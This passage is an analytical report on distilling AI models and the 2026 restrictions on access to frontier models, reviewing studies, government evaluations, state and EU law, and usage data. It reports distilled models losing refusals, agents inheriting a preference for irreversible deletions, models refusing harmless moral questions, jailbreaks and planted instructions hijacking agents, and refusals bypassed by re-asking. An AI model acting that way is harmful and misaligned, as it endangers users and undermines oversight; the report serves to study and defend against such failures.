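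The larger test makes it unlikely that the student's decline was due to chance. But the teacher was itself a poor example of safe behavior, and LLaMA gave substantive answers to 39 of the 50 prompts before tuning, so it had few refusals to lose. The verdicts on student and teacher differed on exactly ten prompts, and the student gave ten more unsafe answers, so it must have failed on every prompt the teacher failed, plus ten others. The student may have learned some unsafe behavior from the teacher as well as losing some safe behavior.

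Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 prompts by one measure, yet the classifier labeled 33 of its answers unsafe. At least 26 answers therefore counted as both refusals and unsafe. An answer can decline a request and still contain dangerous information, but this much overlap suggests that one of the measures is unreliable.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often small models complied with harmful requests after being distilled from larger ones. The researchers paired a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The smaller models had already been trained to refuse. The researchers then trained each one on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions, half to imitate the written reference answers and half to match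 the larger model's probabilities.

The study also compared two formats for the training examples. Chat format marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, as in ordinary chatbot use, while plain format leaves those markers out. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the two broadest tests, with every model tested in chat format.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat format |
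|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Every student became less safe after training in chat format, although none of the training data was harmful. Budathoki and colleagues suspect that the model associates turn markers with refusing, and that training on thousands of harmless exchanges in the same format weakens this association. They found some support for this in the models' internal activity. Earlier research had shown that this activity shifts in a consistent direction when a model reads a harmful request. The direction was almost unchanged in all three students after training in plain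 format (a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical), but the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 after training in chat format.

Distillation may not be the only cause of the weaker refusals, since further training of any kind seems to wear them down. When the researchers trained the same students on the reference answers without a teacher, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly higher than with a teacher. Only LLaMA did much worse with the teacher on HarmBench, at 39.8% against 22.5% without it. Someone copying a closed model through an API can't see its probabilities, so the results without a teacher may be the better guide to what would happen to their student.

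A copier could try to keep the student safe by also collecting the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's commercial model o1-mini and trained three open-weight models on its replies. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The training raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

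The researchers attribute this to o1-mini often not simply refusing. Another model classified a third of its replies as careful answers on the edge of a sensitive subject, such as a safe discussion of a controversial piece of history. A small student model may learn from these replies to engage with the subject without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers removed such replies from the training data, two of the three students became safer than they had been at the start. The original training had lowered all three students' scores on school arithmetic problems by 4 to 8 percentage points, and losses in reasoning persisted after the replies were removed.

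### Protections that do carry over

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour and found that distillation helped in some ways. It compared models distilled from a stronger reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models of the same family and size, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

| Behaviour | Chat models | Distilled models |
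|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score on neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples encouraging them | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Stereotyped answers on neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to answer harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |

The distilled models protected personal data much better than the chat models and were about as polite. On a separate test of harmful requests, however, the distilled models' safety score was 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models. The same kind of training produced models that refused too many harmless moral questions and too few dangerous requests. A copy that seems well behaved in casual use may therefore still comply with dangerous requests.

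DeepSeek built one of the distilled models, the smallest it trained on R1's solutions, from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Kini and colleagues compared it with Qwen's general chat model, which had been through safety training that the mathematics model may never have had. Some of the apparent loss could therefore reflect a different starting point.

A maker who cares about safety can also repair much of the damage. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge when a question calls for treating groups of people differently, for example when a Catholic diocese hires a head of religious education. After training on a teacher's explanations, the models judged more accurately but wrote more harmful explanations. The researchers found the cases that had got worse, asked the teacher for safer explanations and trained the models on those. This cut the number of such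 cases by 73%. Over the whole process, Llama-3-8B's accuracy still rose from 39% to 69%.

Distillation can even add refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), students learned safety behaviour from a teacher that refused nearly every harmless instruction, but did not become over-cautious themselves. However, safety training can weaken a model's reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety data from a different model family cut one small model's rate of unsafe answers by 14.3 percentage points, but when the two families swapped roles, the same procedure lowered a Qwen model's reasoning score by 22.6 points. A company that sells near-frontier performance at a low price therefore has a reason to do less safety training.

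All these students are far smaller than the models that Alibaba or Moonshot release. Most of the experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and relied on another AI model to judge the answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues checked their judge against people on 300 answers, and it disagreed with them about 5% of the time, too little to explain Gemma's decline. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold for large laboratories, which can follow distillation with their own safety training. The experiments show that copying capabilities doesn't automatically copy refusals, and that a careless maker can easily damage the refusals a student already has.

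### Traits hidden in harmless data

A student can also pick up traits of the teacher that appear nowhere in the training text, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the best-known example, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A student could pick up a damaged safety feature in the same way.

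König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of the damage gets through. They suppressed a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activity as it wrote, at five different strengths. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and they trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the answers. A control student trained on the undamaged teacher's answers to the same questions. With $A$ as the share of harmful requests that succeed, the fraction of the damage that passes to the student is

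$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{control student}}}{A_{\text{damaged teacher}} - A_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

A $\tau$ of 0 means that none of the damage passed from teacher to student, and 1 means that all of it did. At the strongest setting, harmful requests succeeded on the Qwen2.5 teacher 92% of the time, up from 4%. They succeeded on its student 60% of the time, compared with 6% for the control. That gives $\tau = (60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. For Llama-2, $\tau$ was 0.32, and almost nothing passed on until the damage to the teacher was severe. The test had only 100 harmful prompts, but these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

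Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then did harmless office tasks, and the researchers discarded every example that mentioned deletion or similar actions. A student trained on the remaining examples still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. In a simulation where the actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

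The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Part of the 35.5% came from distillation itself, since a control student also became more destructive even though its teacher preferred reversible actions. That general effect disappeared once the agents could look into a case before acting, but the effect of the biased teacher remained.

Hidden traits are probably a smaller worry when a Chinese laboratory distils Claude. *Beyond Owls* (2026) recounts the experiments in which a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. Dang and colleagues did see some transfer from Llama to Qwen, so a different base isn't complete protection. The same limit applies to good traits, so Claude's caution is unlikely to pass to Qwen unnoticed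 through answers about programming.

The risk is greater further downstream, where hobbyists often train one Qwen derivative on another's output. If the model generating the examples has had its refusals removed, the model trained on them may lose some of its own, and checking the text for harmful content won't reveal why. Rare behaviour seems harder to pass on this way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models that refused whenever a secret trigger appeared in the request. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained with access to the teachers' probabilities inherited more.

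### Government tests of open-weight models

Experiments on small student models are weak evidence about the large models that people might use in place of a restricted one. Government institutes have tested several of these large models, all published by Chinese laboratories. Google and OpenAI publish open-weight models of their own, and a closed model can be a distilled imitation, so whether a model's weights are public does not settle whether it is a copy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, and its September report added Zhipu, but a model's safeguards may be weak because its developer spent little on them, not because it was distilled.

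CAISI's first large comparison, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reads partly as a promotion of American AI, and in it Commerce Secretary Lutnick declares that DeepSeek trails far behind. Its figures still show how little protection a popular open-weight model had then.

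The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried hijacked an agent built on the model. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but far more often than American ones.

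But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten real flaws in Chrome's code engine and asked it to build working attacks, it never refused. These tasks looked like ordinary technical work, whereas the 30 malicious requests stated a harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise bad intentions in a request's wording better than dangerous work itself, and an attacker has no reason to state those intentions.

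The test compared the models as users normally find them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, and tested the American models with the classifiers that their customers get. The test therefore can't show which developer trained better refusals into its model's weights. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can remove its refusals, so the results show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts.

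The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July mainly measured ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models on the Chrome flaws. However, the institutes had switched off the American models' filters, so an ordinary customer of an American company would get less help than the scores suggest.

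A human expert would need about 20 hours to get through the simulated company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 and K3 reached step 17. K3 completed the whole network in one of ten attempts, but the network has no defenders and attackers aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so this shows only that K3 can sometimes break into a small, poorly protected company.

### Danger depends on ability as well as protection

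K3 was less protected and less capable than the American models. How much it helps an attacker depends on its protections, its capability, and the task.

With their filters off, the best American models completed the network attack in 7 of 10 attempts. K3, which doesn't need to get past any filter, completed it in 10%. If the filters in the public version stopped 95% of attempts, the American model would succeed in about 3.5%, and K3 would be the more useful tool. K3 would have this advantage only if the filters stopped more than six in seven attempts. K3 never took full control of Chrome in 41 cases, so for that task an American model that let through even a few requests would be more dangerous.

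If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. In practice, a reliable jailbreak gets past the filter every time, while a provider may close the account of somebody who keeps failing. A person who runs K3 privately can fail as often as they like. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

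Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt to attack the simulated network costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model achieved less per attempt, so the difference in cost per successful attack is probably smaller.

Fable-coder had its refusals removed, but its makers showed little evidence that training on Fable had made it more capable than the Qwen model it was built on. Resold access to Fable 5 gives the buyer a far more capable model with most of its protections intact. Theft of a frontier model's weights would be worse than either, because the thief would have the model's full capability and could remove its refusals.

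The copies people can download also become more capable over time. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is based on GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on 70 hacking tasks and closer to seven on longer network attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that it can't predict from these results whether open-weight models will match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they do, people will be able to get the same skills without the filters.

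### Legal duties of the maker

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that apply mainly to large developers. California's law (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California law's duties include publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

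Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their strictest requirements apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. In California, a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a transparency report and report incidents.

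Distillation can help a developer stay below the threshold, because the student model gets some of its ability from a model that someone else paid to train. New York's original RAISE Act addressed this by counting a model as a frontier model if its maker had distilled it from one. It defined distillation to include training a smaller model on a larger one's output, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The version the governor signed in March 2026 dropped this clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

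The loss matters less for hobbyists than for big laboratories. Even the original act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so it would not have covered the maker of Qwable, who spent $70. It could have covered a big laboratory whose distilled model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under the final version, such a laboratory has no duties for that model, however capable it is.

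The New York law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so foreign developers aren't exempt. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test and would have the full duties if it offered a large enough model there. Zhipu, which developed what was then probably the world's most capable open-weight model, would probably be too small to count as a large developer in 2027. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and says that revenue has doubled every year since 2022, which would bring it to about $210 million in 2026. A state attorney general would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

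The European Union's AI Act is broader on paper. It applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of location or revenue. These providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many open-source developers from the documentation but not from the other two duties. A model is presumed to fall under the strictest rules, which include risk assessment and reports of serious incidents, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. On a plain reading, a laboratory that trained a model on Claude's answers would have to count the computing used to generate them, although only Anthropic knows how much that was.

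These rules are unlikely to apply to someone who modifies an existing model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. lordx64 used one rented chip for 14 hours, which is far less than that. Regulators would also have to identify lordx64 before they could enforce the rules.

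The laws do even less about leaked weights. In California, the developer of a stolen frontier model must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The thief has none of a frontier developer's duties, because those depend on having trained the model. Ordinary criminal law still applies to hacking, theft and whatever people do with a copy afterwards, but it can be enforced only after the harm has begun and someone has identified the culprit.

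## How access limits divide the AI ecosystem

California, New York and the European Union already impose different duties on developers of similar models. Limits on access can also separate the users of those models, and can create divisions between countries, between vetted and ordinary users, and between closed and open-weight models.

Countries are divided if people in one can use products that people in another can't, or if their rules conflict so much that no single product can comply with them all. Government procurement is good evidence of this, since a ministry that has rebuilt its systems around a domestic supplier can't easily go back. Approval lists and differences between the products each group gets are evidence of a division between vetted and ordinary users. Usage statistics are little help in measuring this second division, because the marketplaces that publish them generally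 don't carry models as restricted as Mythos 5.

The balance between closed and open-weight models is easier to measure than fragmentation, using tokens, spending or downloads. But a rising share for open-weight models doesn't by itself mean the market has fragmented. A company that sends its hard problems to Claude and its routine work to DeepSeek can change the mix at any time. The market has fragmented only if some users can't easily switch back to closed models.

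The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a useful test case. It came without warning and affected almost every customer. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### What governments said and did

Within days, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against depending too heavily on a few powerful AI tools in remarks to Bloomberg, cited in Rambler's *Один запрет США вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде*.

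European governments then asked Washington to restore their access. Britain requested an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the EU also appealed to the White House, since Anthropic had no power to restore access. The same article describes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, both as still negotiating for access to Mythos when the order came and as having lost it, so it is unclear what access ENISA had before the order.

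At home, Britain also appointed a minister of state for AI and a task force in July, and in August it began urgently assessing what losing American models would cost the economy. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays the Financial Times, adds that the government is investing £1.1 billion in AI hardware and £500 million in a sovereign AI fund. It isn't clear that either sum was a response to the order. The hardware money is also small by industry standards. Anthropic agreed in May to pay the rival developer xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so £1.1 billion would cover about five weeks of that contract.

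In Asia, the order mostly added urgency to existing plans. South Korea already had a state-backed competition to build Korean-language models, and the founder of Upstage, a Korean developer, called for as much self-reliance as possible. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. That would have replaced one American supplier with another. Ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to companies the US government had approved.

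Some reported changes came too soon to result from the order. On 19 June, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies. Agencies rarely choose a supplier within a week, so they had probably decided before the order. The merger of the Canadian developer Cohere with Germany's Aleph Alpha also came too early, since an AI Frontiers article from the same day already described it as recent when citing it as a model for cooperation.

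The general ban on foreigners, which drew most of the alarm, ended when Fable 5 returned, but a narrower division between countries remained. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations, and in September Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted American organisations first. Leicht had predicted roughly this sequence in May. He expected new models to go to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, then to companies that pass strict identity checks, and to everyone else months later or only through limited products.

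Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging, because Anthropic couldn't shut out only foreigners and had to withdraw Fable from the whole market. Such a ban is harder to maintain because it hurts Americans too. But this protects foreigners only while providers don't know who their customers are. A provider with a list of approved organisations can exclude foreigners without inconveniencing any American. If identity checks spread to ordinary accounts, providers could eventually do the same with products on general sale.

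### Whether users moved to other models

Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, well before the order. They averaged about 13% of its tokens in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025), and passed American models in February 2026, according to Sinolytics. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counts 30 consecutive weeks in the lead, which suggests the streak began around the start of May. On 2 June, ten days before the order, the investor Tunguz put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify.

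*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) concludes from OpenRouter's daily data that most of the share Anthropic lost after the order went to Zhipu, which released GLM-5.2 within days of it. The table groups the paper's weekly figures.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
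| Zhipu | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Companies not listed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Zhipu, however, probably won its share mainly from the other four Chinese companies. From the second week to the fourth, they lost 8.5 percentage points, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The combined share of the five Chinese companies fell from 67.6% to 65.8%. Even if all the unlisted companies were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about 3 points.

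The change may have been even smaller. In the same study's daily figures, an older Zhipu model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total, so Zhipu's share didn't start at zero. The weekly table seems to omit some models from the first two weeks, which would exaggerate Anthropic's later fall.

GLM-5.2 would have attracted users even without the order, because it was new, cheap and good at programming. *Quantitative Analysis* cites RAND figures showing that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, although no American model had been withdrawn at that time.

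The web company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, which passes requests from companies' software to many models. Vercel publishes data on spending as well as tokens. The figures below come from its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, except for the August figures, which come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures, which come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

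| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

The shift to open-weight models clearly continued after 1 July and sped up once Fable was back, which is hard to explain if people had moved because Fable was missing. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports an open-weight share of 28.4% on 24 June, in the middle of the withdrawal. That was about the average for the month, though a single day is weak evidence.

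Anthropic's models kept at least 61% of all spending through the gateway in every month from December 2025 to August 2026, including June. After Fable returned, nine in ten of the teams using it cut back. More of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5, which cost about half as much, than to any other model.

Google's share of the tokens used for personal assistants more than halved in July, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek, although no order had applied to Google's models. This also suggests that price was a factor. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The saving on a whole task can be smaller, because some cheap models use more tokens. GLM-5.2 needed about 42,000 tokens for a task that took GPT-5.5 16,000, according to *Quantitative Analysis*.

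Part of the rise could still be a slower reaction to the order. A company that saw Fable switched off might spend the summer adapting its software to work with several suppliers, and its use of open-weight models would then grow gradually. The usage figures can't rule this out. There is also no unaffected group for comparison, because Anthropic had cut off access for Americans as well as foreigners.

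The withdrawal was also a mild test of whether losing access drives customers away. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) observed at the time that hardly anyone had built a product around Fable, which had been on sale for three days. Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8. A long ban on a model that thousands of companies depended on could push far more of them to leave.

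By 1 December, Chinese models handled about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. That is close to the four Chinese companies' share in early June. Other figures differ because they measure different things. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives Chinese companies 48% of requests for one week in October, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

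All these numbers leave out most of the market, including the companies' own apps and APIs. Free offers also inflate token counts. Sinolytics attributes one jump of about 150% in OpenRouter's weekly volume to free access to one model from Tencent and one from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

Many of the users in these figures move easily between suppliers. A typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), which reports Vercel's November data. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took the largest share of spending in October, its first full month. The rise of open-weight models therefore shows strong price competition more than a market split into separate camps.

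### Where the alternatives come from

When Fable disappeared, downloadable Chinese models were already widely available. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge much less than foreign competitors. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use helps developers improve the models, which attracts more users. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. In 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads of popular new open models and American developers for 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

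Downloads show which open-weight models people prefer, but not whether anyone stopped using a closed one. They are also concentrated, with 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounting for 99.2% of downloads, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026).

An earlier access limit may have done more to create this supply than the June order did. China's push for technological self-sufficiency accelerated in 2022, after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that China now has its own chips and software, although the controls keep it from the cutting edge.

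Western companies publish weights too. Nvidia offers its Nemotron 3 Ultra for free, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo shows that commercial competition can also lead companies to release open-weight models, since no access limit prevented Amazon's customers from buying closed ones.

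Governments outside the United States and China have a harder task. According to AI Frontiers, the EU had scaled down its plans for AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) before the June order. In November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion. Meta alone expected to invest $125 billion in 2026, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

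European researchers disagree about whether to compete. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe won't be able to build rivals to Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade policy threats.

Leicht proposes a similar bargain. A country would offer an American company cheap energy for its data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the company broke the promise, the country could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. Such a contract couldn't have exempted Anthropic from the June order, but it would give American companies a strong reason to lobby against the next one. Computing power is scarce enough that the offer would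 give the country real leverage, and it would cost less than building a frontier model.

### Chinese restrictions and countermeasures

Chinese and American users would be separated even without the US government's orders. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China or Hong Kong, and China's internet controls and AI rules also keep foreign services out. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services that are open to the public and could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures also let regulators block foreign services that don't comply. An American company entering the Chinese market would therefore have to satisfy both governments.

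Suspicion now extends to tools that Chinese programmers get through resellers. China's industry ministry has alleged that Claude Code contains a "backdoor", according to Sinolytics. A Chinese company that took the allegation seriously would avoid Claude even if Anthropic lifted every limit on access.

In September 2026 China rejected the American accusations of distillation and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). China did not specify the measures, but it could, for example, stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their best weights. Foreign users could keep the files they had already downloaded but would not get later improvements. Companies that had adopted Chinese models to escape US government control would then depend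 on the Chinese government.

### How division weakens oversight

An outside evaluator can find a dangerous ability only by testing the model that has it. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A British government source feared that this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but this is unconfirmed, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI gave the institute early access to its Astra model that month, so there was probably no general American ban on sharing unreleased models with the institute.

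The institute had earlier made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. American evaluators might have found the same weakness, but a second team with its own methods can catch what the first misses.

When an evaluator finds a flaw or a company notices an attack, the people protecting other models and other countries need to hear about it. California, New York and the EU each require reports to their own authorities, with different thresholds. An attacker can use a model hosted in one country against a hospital in another, so the company may report a misused account to one regulator while the hospital reports a break-in to a second. Unless the regulators share their reports, neither sees the whole attack. AI Frontiers therefore suggests that countries such as France, Britain, Canada and Japan align how they evaluate models and monitor incidents. The United States also announced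 a channel for AI incidents with China after the two presidents met in September, which may help in the worst cases if both sides use it.

Even after a warning, each developer has to decide whether the problem is serious and pay for its own fix, as does everyone who runs downloaded weights. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June order works only on Anthropic's service, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7, which could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

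People who dislike a safeguard can then move to a model without it. The platform that served life scientists did this after Anthropic's ban. Anthropic could no longer see the requests, and the next provider had no reason to know about the ban.

A developer can also use distillation to keep its model under the computing threshold in California's law, or publish its weights outside a market whose rules it finds too strict. People in that market can often still download them. The rules make both choices possible, but neither is a documented response to the June order.

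Access limits cause only some of these problems. Separate fixes and uneven rules are normal in any market with many developers, even one where everybody can buy every model. The limits contribute most by keeping some evaluators out and by giving excluded users a reason to go where the provider can't see them.

### The case for several suppliers

Depending on one supplier is also risky. If every hospital and ministry used the same model, one flaw would expose them all, and one government could cut off their access. AI Frontiers expected the June order to do little short-term harm to Europe, largely because other models, including GPT-5.5 and open-weight ones, could do most of the same work.

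Open weights also help evaluators. Britain's institute could test Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published, but it had to wait for Mythos 5.1. American evaluators ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers without needing Zhipu's cooperation. Researchers who hold the weights can repeat each other's experiments on the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only through an API. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) makes this argument and adds that governments and regulated companies can keep sensitive data on machines they control.

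When IDC wrote in July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly asked the US government to restrict open models linked to unauthorised distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and others signed a letter against premature restrictions. Several signatories benefit from open models, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Meta and Mistral have published models of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because free models limit what they can charge. Neither side's motives change the benefits of open models to outside researchers or the risks of releasing weights that nobody can recall.

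The number of models on offer is a poor guide to how independent they are. Two DeepSeek models handled about 38% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November, but more than 40 companies host the more popular one, so no single company can turn it off. The 100,000 derivatives of Qwen have many different makers, but a flaw in the original could affect a large number of them.

Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe needs several providers of its own because it can't count on commercial companies to keep publishing weights. That would protect Europe from both Washington and Beijing, but regulators would have more models to test and more developers to notify about each flaw. Common tests and shared incident reports would reduce that burden without requiring everyone to use the same model. Governments could require both in public contracts, which would give even small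 suppliers a reason to take part.

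## Defences against copying and what they cost

Unauthorised distillation leaves evidence mainly on the machines of the provider and its cloud partners, so stopping it is largely up to them. A copier must obtain accounts, send a very large number of requests undetected, and receive outputs worth training on. Providers have built defences against each of these steps.

### Checks on accounts

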